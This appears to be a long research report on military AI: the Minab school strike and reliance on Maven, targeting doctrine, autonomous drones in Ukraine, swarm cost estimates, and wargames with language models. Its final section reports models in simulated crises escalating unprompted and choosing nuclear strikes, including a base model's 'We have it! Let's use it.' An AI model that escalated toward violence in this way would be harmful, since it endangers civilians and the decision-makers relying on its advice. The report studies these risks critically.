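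In early April the prosecutor in Minab gave a final toll of 156, made up of 120 students, 26 teachers, the unborn child of one of those teachers, seven parents, a bus driver and a technician from a nearby clinic (DeCamp 2026, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*). Bloomberg counted more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Airwars, a group that documents civilian deaths, recorded victims by name and age and counted more than 100 schoolchildren killed (*As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*). The later counts are fairly close, at just over 150 dead, about 120 of them children. Many reports call the building a girls' school, but the prosecutor listed 73 boys and 47 girls among the students killed.

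A preliminary American review in early March found that the United States was probably responsible for the school strike. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then announced a formal investigation under a general from outside Central Command. Officials later told Bloomberg that the investigation had been nearly complete for several months. In October, Hegseth's advisers were planning to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon maintained that the investigation was continuing. A House defence bill would require the Pentagon to hand over the report within 30 days of its completion. A Senate committee voted to restrict Hegseth's travel funds until he releases it, according to Amnesty International USA. As of 26 November, the Pentagon had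 not released the findings, O'Connor reported.

In September a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. The mission found that American forces had not adequately verified the intelligence they acted on, which placed a senior Iranian commander at the site (The Straits Times, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*). It considered this reckless, not just negligent. It also found that the school was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile (Gulf News, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*). The US government rejected the findings.

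AI could have contributed to the strike by misclassifying the school, by passing on someone else's mistake, or by giving staff a reason not to check. The evidence is much stronger for some of these possibilities than for others.

The evidence so far suggests that people were responsible for the misclassification. Satellite images show walls and entrances separating the school from the base by 2017, and play markings and a soccer pitch on the grounds by 2018. An American analyst noticed changes in 2019 but logged them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, and the site remained listed as a Revolutionary Guard facility. A Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also attributed the strike to a probable intelligence error on the target list. Albergotti concluded that humans were to blame and that AI probably would not have made this mistake, since even a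 search of Iranian business listings turned up the school.

Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation told Bloomberg that the site entered Maven with an outdated classification and came out among the recommended targets for the first day. They did not make clear whether an AI model ranked the site or staff did so with the program's ordinary functions.

The officials' most important claim was that some people at Central Command relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is not clear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Both accounts can be true, because Maven may have worked as Palantir intended while its users counted on a check that the software did not perform.

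The claim of over-reliance still rests on unnamed officials' descriptions of an unpublished investigation. *US senator calls for stronger human oversight of military AI*, published in November by the Iranian agency ABNA24, quoted Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democratic senator on the armed services committee, as saying there was "no reason to believe" that AI was involved in targeting in Iran, but that she needed to know for certain. Her statement is hard to reconcile with what Central Command has said about its AI tools, though it suggests that Congress has been told little. People with knowledge of the investigation have alleged that AI contributed to the strike on the school, but no public evidence shows that it did or connects a language model to the choice of target.

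Hegseth had also cut the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90%, and Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one. None of the teams' specialists reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews were routine but not mandatory, and Bloomberg's reporters could not determine whether one would have raised doubts about the school. The order for an overwhelming first day also left less time to finalise targets.

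A more capable system that examined the images itself would probably have noticed the playground, so greater capability could remove the stale classification as a cause. But it would also make staff more likely to assume that the machine had already checked. The Patriot crew in 2003 had no evidence beyond what their computer had already used. At Minab there was further evidence, in the analyst's note and on the public internet, but nobody used it to stop the strike.

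### What an approval is worth

In April 2026, weeks after the Minab investigation began, the Pentagon approved a new edition of its joint targeting doctrine, the manual on how the US armed forces decide what to attack. The manual is unclassified but not public, and Bloomberg reviewed a copy. It describes current practice as having a human in the loop, who initiates actions. A new chapter on the future predicts "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put the human on the loop. According to the manual, the speed of war and rivals' progress in AI may require completely autonomous systems.

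An officer "in the loop" must approve each strike, so one who is distracted or overwhelmed delays it. If the officer is instead "on the loop," where the system acts unless someone objects, the same inattention lets the strike happen. The difference is smaller where officers approve strikes automatically, as they reportedly did in Gaza, but an officer who has to approve each strike can at least slow down.

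The drafters warned that the military "must exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight", and wrote that automation does not replace human thinking. They kept commanders responsible for what happens in their areas and called for unambiguous ethical guidelines, though they did not supply any. But they also expected AI to shorten the time from detecting a target to firing at it. Reviewers cannot be more careful if the faster pace leaves them no time, so the warning needs to be backed by a rule, such as a minimum time for each review or a limit on how many targets one person handles in a shift.

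A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. That statement is about present systems, so it is consistent with a chapter about future ones. On the day Bloomberg's report appeared, the Pentagon also announced a network of AI agents to assist commanders with targeting. It is not known whether the doctrine drew on the Iran war. A military spokesperson attributed the changes to a process of several years.

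Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told lawmakers at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" (quoted in Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). She argued that the person who makes the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation. She doubted that someone supervising several AI systems could spot a wrong recommendation and step in before it did harm, and said that AI in Ukraine had cut the time for some decisions from hours to minutes. Abraham's article on Lavender was also entered into the record of the hearing, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*.

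She made an argument in her testimony but did not measure how often reviewers fail. Her argument explains why human approval is weak evidence that anyone exercised judgment. For example, the officer who spent 20 seconds confirming that a target was male also approved the strike.

### When volume outruns accuracy

The earlier calculation for the Patriot gave the share of a machine's judgements that turn out to be uncaught errors. For targeting software the number of judgements matters as well:

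unnoticed errors = recommendations × error rate × share of errors that reviewers miss

In an invented example, an older system makes 100 recommendations a day and 5% of them are wrong. Reviewers miss 40% of the errors. A newer system is wrong only 0.5% of the time, but reviewers trust it more and miss 90% of its errors.

| System | Recommendations a day | Error rate | Share missed | Unnoticed errors a day |
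|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 100 | 5% | 40% | 2 |
| Newer, with many more targets | 5,000 | 0.5% | 90% | 22.5 |
| Newer, with the same number of targets | 100 | 0.5% | 90% | 0.45 |

At the same volume, the newer system reduces unnoticed errors by more than three-quarters, even with badly distracted reviewers. At 5,000 recommendations a day, unnoticed errors instead rise more than elevenfold. They match the older system's total when the newer one makes about 444 recommendations a day. The higher volume is the main cause of the increase. Even if reviewers stayed as alert as before and missed only 40% of the errors, 10 a day would still get through at 5,000 recommendations.

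Volume also makes it harder for reviewers to stay alert. Reviewing 5,000 recommendations for 20 seconds each takes about 28 hours of staff time, enough to spend almost 17 minutes on each of 100 recommendations. To keep the longer review at the higher volume, an army would need 50 times as many reviewers, but much of the software's appeal is that it saves staff.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, which favors the system. Feldstein warned that when software does so much of the work of combining intelligence, a design flaw can easily cause outsized problems. A rule that mistakes one type of clinic for a barracks would repeat the mistake in every town with such a clinic. The error rate may also rise as the list grows, because a country has a limited number of real military targets. Once planners have used up the obvious ones, as Cooper reportedly said they mostly had by July, a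 demand for more leads to doubtful sites.

Unnoticed errors also do not necessarily add to the number of deaths, because commanders may never act on a recommendation, or may use it in place of a less careful strike that they would have ordered anyway. If the software only sped up the planning of a fixed number of attacks, better accuracy would very probably save lives. Greater capability lowers the error rate, but commanders decide how many targets they want, and faster software lets them ask for more.

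### The case for more AI in targeting

Several targeting experts told Bloomberg that more AI may be the remedy for mistakes like Minab. Software could compare every proposed target with public sources such as Google Maps and send anything odd to a person. The new doctrine's drafters also expect AI to test information about a target by comparing data from several platforms. The Belfer Center's paper describes systems that pause an attack when they detect passing civilians or the symbols that mark humanitarian sites. Palantir has since added functions to Maven that recheck the underlying intelligence and flag reasons to disqualify a target. A person familiar with the work said the functions had already caught some anomalies.

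Software does not get tired, so an automatic check can examine the last target of the day as thoroughly as the first. In the invented example, a check that caught 80% of the errors that people missed would reduce the daily total from 22.5 to 4.5. It would have to catch more than 91% to bring the newer system below the older one's two errors a day. It would also need fresh evidence, because checking an outdated database entry against the same database would not reveal the error.

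Staff may also check less themselves once they know that software is checking. At Minab, some staff reportedly expected Maven to catch inconsistencies even before Palantir had built the new functions. An automatic check would be safer if a flag stopped the strike until a named person had cleared it, because no one would have to notice a warning on a crowded screen.

Larry Lewis, who founded CNA's centre on autonomy and AI and advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, is sympathetic to such tools, but he told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for them and so do not get them. In his experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that merely copies existing tasks can make the same error faster. He thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards, because the military then cannot know whether its tools are making things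 better or worse.

Some of the tests would be fairly simple. Investigators could run Maven's new functions on the target list as it stood on 27 February, using only data available that day, and count the bad entries they catch and the sound ones they flag by mistake. They should exclude Minab, because Palantir's engineers knew about it when they wrote the software. In exercises, investigators could plant known errors among the recommendations to measure what share reviewers miss, and whether they miss more once they have an automatic check to rely on. The Pentagon's unreleased report could show what Maven displayed about the school and who looked at it.

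Evidence from the strikes themselves would be the hardest to get. Investigators would have to assess civilian deaths after every attack, including those that commanders believed had gone well, and compare strikes on similar targets planned with and without the software. They would also need to publish total civilian deaths as well as deaths per strike, because even if AI made each strike safer, more civilians could die overall if the number of strikes grew fast enough.

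## Autonomous drones in Ukraine

The officers who approved targets in Gaza and Iran had little time to check them but could still call off an attack, whereas drone pilots in Ukraine often lose contact with their own weapon. The most common Ukrainian-built drones are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot flies by watching video from an onboard camera. The video and the pilot's commands travel on separate radio signals. An enemy can jam both by drowning them out with radio noise, and the drone then misses or crashes. According to Trench Art's *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026), Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak who served with a Ukrainian FPV team until early 2025, came away disillusioned and called such drones "highly susceptible to electronic-warfare jamming".

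Pilots lose contact for other reasons too. Ukrainian forces use the Hornet, a mid-range strike drone made by Perennial Autonomy. It communicates through a Starlink satellite terminal, and a steep dive can break the connection just before impact (UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*).

Euromaidan Press reported that by 2024 Russia had begun to control some drones through a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot interrupt. The cable keeps the pilot in control, but the drone can fly only as far as the cable reaches. The alternative is software that finishes the attack when the signal fails, and Russia has the same incentive to use it. According to International Business Times Australia's *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*, Ukrainian intelligence believes that Russia's V2U drone navigates by comparing camera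 images with stored pictures of the terrain because Ukrainian jamming has made satellite navigation unreliable.

### How a drone finishes an attack alone

Engineers call the software's part of the flight *terminal guidance*. Usually, the pilot first flies the drone to the area by hand. Onboard recognition software scans the image for objects of interest, classifies each one as, for example, a truck or a person, and tracks it as it moves. The pilot marks one of these objects, and the software then corrects the drone's course to keep it in view. If the signal drops, the drone keeps flying until it hits the object.

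The pilot therefore still decides whether to attack, what to attack and when to hand over, but can't change these decisions after the signal drops. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by an American think tank, found that drones could lock on from about 1 km away in combat and up to 2 km in ideal conditions, compared with 300 metres earlier. At an assumed speed of 100 km/h, a drone covers a kilometre in 36 seconds, which is long enough for a civilian car to pull up beside the target. CSIS notes that operators can override the software, but only while the link works.

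The same study contains the most widely quoted figures on performance. Autonomous navigation raised the share of successful strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%, and crews needed one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. CSIS based the study on interviews with officials and with manufacturers, who had products to sell. Nobody flew guided and unguided drones against the same targets under the same jamming, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Success was also loosely defined, because Ukrainian forces expected a hit within a "reasonable radius" rather than on a precise point.

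The evidence that the method can work is better. A soldier from Ukraine's 58th brigade who hit a tank through heavy interference said his team "simply could not hit it" without the guidance (*Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*). CEPA, another think tank, described a Khartiia Brigade strike on a vehicle about 20 km from the launch point, in which the drone stayed locked on although the video link kept faltering. These accounts are specific and believable, but both describe successful attacks, so they don't show how often the method fails.

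Manufacturers claim greater capabilities. ZIR System told CSIS that its kit, roughly the size of a bar of soap, can lock onto a target from 1 km away, fly the drone autonomously for up to 3 km and hit within about 90 cm, even when the target is moving at 64 km/h. The company trained the software to recognise civilian cars and minivans as well as tanks and infantry. Recognising civilian vehicles can help a drone avoid civilians or attack them, depending on its instructions.

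CSIS also found that recognition gets worse in fog, rain, snow, darkness and densely built towns. Decoys such as inflatable tanks confuse both software and people. Military analyst Oleksii Hetman told UNN in *Without GPS and constant communication* that a drone compares what its camera sees with stored examples and does not understand a situation the way an operator does.

The number of AI-guided drones is harder to establish. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, estimated that the military wanted at least half of its 2025 purchases to have AI guidance (Breaking Defense (2025)). Her figure is an outsider's estimate of a goal and doesn't show how many of these drones the military received.

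By May 2026, one Ukrainian corps was sending out so many Hornet drones that they occasionally crossed paths while hunting supply trucks up to 100 miles behind the front, according to Trench Art's *More Of Ukraine's A.I. Drones Roam Deeper Into The Russian Logistical Zone* (2026). Trench Art describes the hunting as autonomous. But Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses lessons for a Ukrainian drone regiment, told Business Insider that every system on the battlefield still kept a human in the loop to a significant degree. In June, Valle reported in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (2026) that people still flew the drones by hand and neural networks steered only the last stretch.

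### The Zaporizhzhia strike

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone killed three people, including a 19-year-old student, beside a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Ukrainian investigators concluded that the drone had chosen its own target. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises the New York Times investigation, an operator apparently programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station, where its software was meant to pick something to hit, such as a propane tank.

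The evidence for this is fairly good. The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals, and recovered drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. Missing antennas alone prove little, because a drone could follow a fixed route to a fixed point, as Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out. The code is stronger evidence. Russia had not encrypted the onboard computers, so investigators could read which kinds of object the software had learned to attack.

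However, the investigators work for one side in the war. The Times photographed the computers in two other drones, but its article did not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. Bondar told the Times that, if the findings are correct, these are the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone of this kind. Self-targeting drones may have killed people earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that Ukrainian quadcopters killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024. That is hard to reconcile with CSIS's finding in 2025 that full autonomy had not yet reached the battlefield. Ukraine has also tested self-targeting drones in occupied Crimea.

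The drone was heading for propane tanks at a petrol station when it failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The immediate cause was bad flying, which better software would probably fix. But a drone that flew well would have hit the tanks and might have killed more people. Russian operators had chosen the station as the target, and a more capable drone would not have changed that choice.

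### How rivalry takes the pilot out

Each side gains by jamming, because jamming makes the enemy's piloted drones miss. Each also gains by adding terminal guidance, whatever the other side does. At the midpoints of CSIS's ranges for success rates, an army needs about 667 piloted drones to make 100 successful strikes, but only about 133 guided ones. An army that refused guidance would have to build five times as many drones or accept far fewer hits. Both armies could therefore end up with weapons that their pilots cannot call back, even if neither wanted them, because each has to respond to the other's jamming.

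Terminal guidance works only if the link lasts until the pilot has seen and marked the target. If a jammer cuts the link 5 km out, before the pilot can do this, the commander must either let the drone choose a target or give up the attack. One of UNN's experts described drones that an operator guides to an area and that search for a target by themselves once contact fails. He also warned that an error on a long autonomous flight could endanger friendly troops or civilians. The Zaporizhzhia drones had no link to a pilot, so the software had to make the final choice.

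CSIS found that Ukraine's military, which has fewer soldiers than Russia's, hopes to take people out of direct combat and use as much autonomy as helps it fight. Zhluktenko's side also sees a chance for one operator to run many drones. The officers CSIS interviewed wanted humans to keep making the decision to attack, but jamming creates pressure to automate that decision. A shortage of soldiers would give Ukraine some reason to automate it even with a perfect radio link.

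More capable drones would strengthen this pressure, because a commander loses less by letting a drone choose targets if it chooses them well. Better technology could instead produce links between drones and operators that nobody can jam. That would remove one reason for giving up control, but it wouldn't fix the shortage of operators. A treaty on autonomous weapons would have to change both sides' incentives at once, and each side would worry that the other could switch on target selection with a software update.

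The United States is creating a military command for this kind of warfare. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would put the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on a memo of 30 November that requires the command to reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027. Officials were to set out robotics career fields by 4 December, consult Congress on the command's powers by the end of that month and nominate a commander by 7 January.

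A new unified command needs authorisation from Congress, but the memo says the defence secretary can delegate his existing powers if legislation does not pass. It describes the command's mission as quickly building "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and "winning the cost exchange", meaning that each American drone should cost less than what it destroys or forces the enemy to spend. The Pentagon's rules on human judgment over the use of force are in a separate directive. A command judged by speed, numbers and cost will tend to see a slow human check as a drawback, unless it must also answer for the quality of that check.

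### The predictability problem

Before using a weapon, a commander needs to know what it will attack and under what conditions. Aguirre pointed out that this is already difficult with autonomous weapons, because war produces situations that their training did not cover. He added that when autonomous weapons fight each other, an enemy who has worked out a weapon's rules can set traps for it. A weapon that improvises is harder to trick than one that follows simple, fixed rules, but its own commander also understands it less well.

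Zaporizhzhia's defenders have started to exploit the predictability of autonomous drones. Tom's Hardware reports that they have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition, and have put up roughly 240 miles of anti-drone netting. CSIS lists decoys among the main weaknesses of recognition software, but also says AI can recognize them. These claims can both be true at different times, because each side keeps changing its decoys and the other keeps retraining its software. Retraining makes it harder for commanders to rely on past tests, since a drone that passed in March may be running different software in April.

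Aguirre's two demands conflict less than they appear to. A commander mainly needs to know the drone's limits: the area it will stay in, the objects it may attack and when it will abort. An enemy also gains from knowing tactical details, such as the direction of approach. A drone could pick one of eight directions at random and still never leave its assigned area. The enemy would then have to guard all eight, and the commander would lose nothing important. More capable software should make this easier, because it could vary its tactics within complicated limits and would be harder to fool with a plastic sheet.

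However, enemies can exploit these limits. If a drone never attacks near hospitals, an enemy who discovers this can protect his trucks by parking them beside a hospital. The drone's commander then has a reason to loosen the rule or keep it secret, and secrecy makes it harder for anyone outside the army to check that the rule exists.

Greater capability helps least when autonomous systems meet each other. An enemy drone, unlike a truck, might change its behaviour in response to a drone's software, in which case what each machine does depends on the other. An army can test its drones against its own equipment and captured models, but not against the software the enemy installed last week. If each side has ten types of drone, there are 100 pairings to test, and an update to one enemy type makes ten of those tests out of date. Better software also gives each machine more possible responses and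 shortens the time between them. Aguirre feared exchanges too fast for people to stop, in which any system that paused to let them intervene would be at a disadvantage.

So greater capability probably eases the problem when a drone attacks a truck and worsens it when two adaptive systems fight. The second claim still rests on reasoning about how such systems would work. In 2025 CSIS found only small experiments with swarms (groups of drones that communicate and adapt together), so the war has not yet tested the claim on any significant scale.

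### Drone swarms as weapons of mass destruction

Aguirre also argued that some autonomous weapons should count as weapons of mass destruction. He used a definition based on people: with such a weapon, one person can cause many deaths without an army to carry out the orders. His example was the "slaughterbot", a tiny drone that recognises a person and kills them with a small charge. He supposed that factories could make one for $100, that half of the drones would succeed, and that delivering them would double the cost:

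cost per death = (price × 2) ÷ success rate = ($100 × 2) ÷ 0.5 = $400

Killing 100,000 people would then take 200,000 drones and cost $40 million. Aguirre thought this was comparable to the cost of a nuclear weapon, and that the drones would be far cheaper to develop.

Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, who studied whether military AI could cause a global catastrophe, checked Aguirre's cost comparison between drones and nuclear weapons. They cite a price of $48.5 million for an American Minuteman III missile with three warheads. Aguirre estimates that one 100-kiloton explosion over San Francisco would kill 200,000 people. If the missile killed only that many, it would cost about $243 per death, which is less than Aguirre's figure for drones. This leaves out the cost of developing nuclear weapons, which is Aguirre's stronger argument. Maas and colleagues concluded that drones look somewhat less cost-effective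 than most existing weapons of mass destruction, but might attract states that cannot obtain nuclear material.

Prices from the war suggest that $100 is still too low. The Zaporizhzhia drones carried Nvidia Jetson Orin computers, whose cheapest versions sell for $249. The table uses $249 as the price of a whole drone, which leaves out the airframe, battery and explosive. It keeps Aguirre's doubling for delivery and uses the midpoints of CSIS's success rates. Those rates describe strikes on military targets, and a successful strike does not necessarily kill anyone.

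| Price of a drone | Success rate | Cost per death | Cost of 100,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 (Aguirre) | 50% | $400 | $40 million |
| $249 | 50% | $996 | $99.6 million |
| $249 | 75% | $664 | $66.4 million |
| $249 | 15% | $3,320 | $332 million |

A state could afford even the highest figure. Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelenskyy says internal Russian documents show plans to spend $12 billion on jet drones and loitering munitions in 2027 (Zoria, 2026, *Ukraine’s jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%*). Cheaper chips could lower the cost, since CSIS found Ukrainian engineers training small AI models to run on inexpensive hardware.

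The objection about production has held up less well than the one about price. Maas and colleagues cited a 2019 forecast that the world would buy about 2,000 attack drones and 80,000 surveillance drones over the following decade. Ukraine alone built nearly 2 million drones of all kinds in 2024, and both Ukraine and Russia now make several million a year. Maas and colleagues did acknowledge that determined states might increase production rapidly, as these two have.

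They counted an event as a global catastrophe if it killed at least a million people across several regions. On Aguirre's assumptions, that would take 2 million drones, about one year of Ukrainian output at the 2024 rate. But the fighting that year killed far fewer than a million people. Many of the drones carried only cameras, and soldiers disperse, take cover, jam drones and shoot back. Aguirre's 50% success rate might apply to an unprepared crowd, but it cannot apply to people who expect an attack.

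Range is another obstacle. Turchin estimated in *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* that a small battery-powered drone flies for about 10 minutes and covers 1–2 km, so somebody must bring the swarm close to its victims. At his figure of 100 g each, 200,000 drones would weigh 20 tonnes, and Aguirre thought such a swarm could fit in one shipping container. In June 2025, Ukraine showed that hidden delivery can work on a smaller scale by smuggling drones close to Russian air bases in trucks and, by its own account, hitting 41 aircraft. It said that some drones that lost their signal used AI to continue along planned routes and armed their warheads automatically when they detected a target.

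In 2018, Turchin asked whether drones could kill everyone. One $30 drone for each of roughly 10 billion people would cost $300 billion before delivery. He assumed that no superpower would pay more than $100 billion, which implies a price of at most $10 per drone, and thought that the price might have to fall below $1. He also treated the other common objections as conditions for such a catastrophe. Drone swarms would have to arrive before general AI. The drones would need a range of more than 1,000 km, perhaps with the help of carrier drones, and would have to get past defences. Some state would also have to build swarms for use against civilians, or lose control of them through a cyberattack or a mistaken command in a severe conflict.

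Most of these conditions look distant. The computer in a self-targeting drone costs at least 25 times Turchin's upper price limit. At 10 million drones a year, the world would need 1,000 years to make 10 billion. Defences work to a degree, and Ukraine now shoots down 55% of Russia's jet drones, according to Zoria. The condition about intentions is less reassuring, because local officials told reporters that Russia's autonomous tests around Zaporizhzhia had targeted petrol stations and fuel pumps as well as military sites. Turchin put the chance of extinction by drone swarm at roughly 1%, and thought drones were much more likely to add to the damage of a world war.

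Whether drone swarms count as weapons of mass destruction therefore depends on how many deaths the term requires. A swarm attack that kills thousands or tens of thousands of people in an unprepared city looks feasible for a state within a few years. Killing a million would require stockpiles, delivery and surprise on a scale that no army has shown, and human extinction is a remote possibility.

Under Aguirre's own definition, however, the main barrier to an attack has been the number of people it needs. If every drone needs a pilot, launching 200,000 at once takes 200,000 pilots, and some of them may refuse to kill civilians. Drones that choose their own targets remove both obstacles. Greater capability would make this danger worse even if drones never became cheaper.

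Maas and colleagues still judged autonomous swarms unlikely to cause a global catastrophe in the near term, partly because states already have weapons that kill more people. They thought AI was far more likely to contribute to one by influencing decisions about nuclear weapons.

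## Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Maas and colleagues worried more about AI's influence on nuclear decisions than about drones. There is no public record of a language model advising a leader in a nuclear crisis, so researchers have used wargames, in which players act for governments or commanders and decide what to do as a crisis unfolds. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*). Models may still shape the assessments and options those people receive.

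### Eight countries and 27 actions

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) added a numerical measure of escalation to these exercises. In its game, a single language model played all eight invented countries. The game ran for 14 turns, each representing a day. On each turn, the model wrote a short private assessment for each country and then chose from 27 actions, which ranged from trade talks and disarmament to cyberattacks and nuclear strikes. Another model summarised the consequences for the next turn.

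The researchers ran each of five models ten times in each of three scenarios, which began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no incident. Even the neutral scenario contained some conflict, because some countries wanted to change the world order and others wanted to preserve it.

Each action had a score: −2 for de-escalation, 0 for keeping the status quo, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for a nuclear attack. The researchers added up each country's actions for the day and averaged the eight totals.

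All five models escalated at the start, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation over the 14 days. In the neutral scenario, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from 10.15 to 26.02. In some runs the score rose by more than 50% in a single turn, and the researchers found no pattern that would have let them predict when. The models also kept building up their armed forces, although they could have gained political stability by disarming.

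The average score can hide rare disasters, because five acts of non-violent escalation count as much as one nuclear attack. In the neutral scenario, Llama 2 averaged 4.44 and GPT-4 averaged 9.78, even though Llama 2 used nuclear weapons about four times in its ten runs and GPT-4 never did. GPT-4 scored higher partly because it took roughly three times as many actions.

The researchers also tested GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. About 7% of its actions in the neutral scenario were nuclear attacks. Its stated reason for one of them was "We have it! Let's use it." The comparison isn't exact, because GPT-4-Base was given less of the game's history, but it suggests that much of GPT-4's restraint came from the later training and not from general ability. Rivera and colleagues warned that such training seems easy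 to undo.

Elbaum and Panter (2025) replied in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* that ordinary users can reduce escalation without technical skill. They reran the neutral scenario with one small model, Mistral-7B, ten times for each change they tried. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, from 1 to 0.01 cut the average escalation score by 48%. Asking the model to write down its thoughts about de-escalation before it acted cut the score by 57%, from 6.37 to 2.76. That request added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800. Giving the model a short summary of research on escalation cut the score by only 8%.

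Elbaum and Panter concluded that calls to restrict language models in national security were premature. Their results show that the escalation in Rivera's game depended partly on settings and wording. But if one added request can halve a model's aggression, a differently worded one might increase it. The countries still escalated over the 14 days, no matter which change the researchers made.

Nuclear attacks disappeared when the model considered de-escalation first, but ten runs are too few to rule them out. A model that used nuclear weapons in a quarter of its runs would have about a 6% chance of not using them in any of ten runs. Elbaum and Panter meant Mistral-7B to be a hard test because they expected it to escalate more than the larger models, but its starting score was lower than GPT-4's in the original study. They also did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so they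 could not show whether restraint made those aims harder to achieve.

### The same crisis with human experts

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso et al., 2024) compared language models with 214 people from the armed forces, intelligence, government and academia, playing in 48 teams. In the fictional crisis, an American aircraft carrier and its escorts faced a large number of small Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. The teams advised the US president in two rounds and could choose from 21 actions, none of them nuclear. In the first round, they recommended when to fire and how to use a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, they responded after the weapon had misfired and caused casualties among the Chinese crews.

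GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same crisis separately, with 80 games for each set-up. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the human teams did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. The researchers could not detect a difference for these actions, but there were only 48 human teams, so the real gaps may be wider.

The models were more cautious than the experts in some ways. In the first round, all three were more inclined to hold fire unless someone fired on them. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing than the experts to use the AI weapon for automated targeting. There was no clear pattern in the second round.

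The models were bad at simulating disagreement. One model wrote the whole team's discussion, and the players in it maintained what the researchers called a "farcical harmony". Describing the players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change their choices. This is a serious weakness if staff use a model to rehearse how their colleagues or an enemy might react, because the rehearsal will leave out anyone who objects.

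GPT-3.5 also fired on the Chinese boats more often when the briefing included the president's priorities. Avoiding escalation came third on that list, after protecting American lives and the ships, and the model may have been following the order.

### Payne's nuclear tournament

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) put three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, in a two-sided nuclear crisis loosely based on the early Cold War. Each pair played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time.

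The models had 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. Payne gave each option a value between −95 and 1,000, but the models could not see these values. A limited nuclear strike had a value of 450, and a threat to destroy major cities had a value of 850. To simulate accidents, the game had a 5–15% chance of replacing any nuclear-level action a model chose with one up to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident knew about it.

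At least one side reached 450 or more in 95% of the games, and 850 or more in 76%. Payne describes the 95% as games with tactical nuclear use, but that figure may be slightly too high for this because two of the options above 450 are threats and some of the moves were accidents. Three games ended in all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it deliberately in one of them. In the other two, GPT-5.2 had chosen lesser nuclear options, and the accident rule turned them into all-out attacks.

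No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. When a model de-escalated, it only used less force. Opponents seldom retreated in response to nuclear threats, de-escalating after just 25% of nuclear-level actions.

GPT-5.2's behavior differed most between games with and without a deadline. Without a deadline, it lost all four games against the other models, Claude and Gemini, but it won six of eight with one. It reached 450 in one of its six games without a deadline, including games against itself, and in all eight games with a deadline.

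Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from the effect of the stories that accompanied them. In one deadline scenario, the side striking first would probably survive, and in another, defeat would destroy the model's government. Better evidence for the effect of deadlines comes from a race for mining rights, where national survival was not at stake in the prompt. GPT-5.2 still escalated to between 450 and 725 in those games.

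### The same question five times

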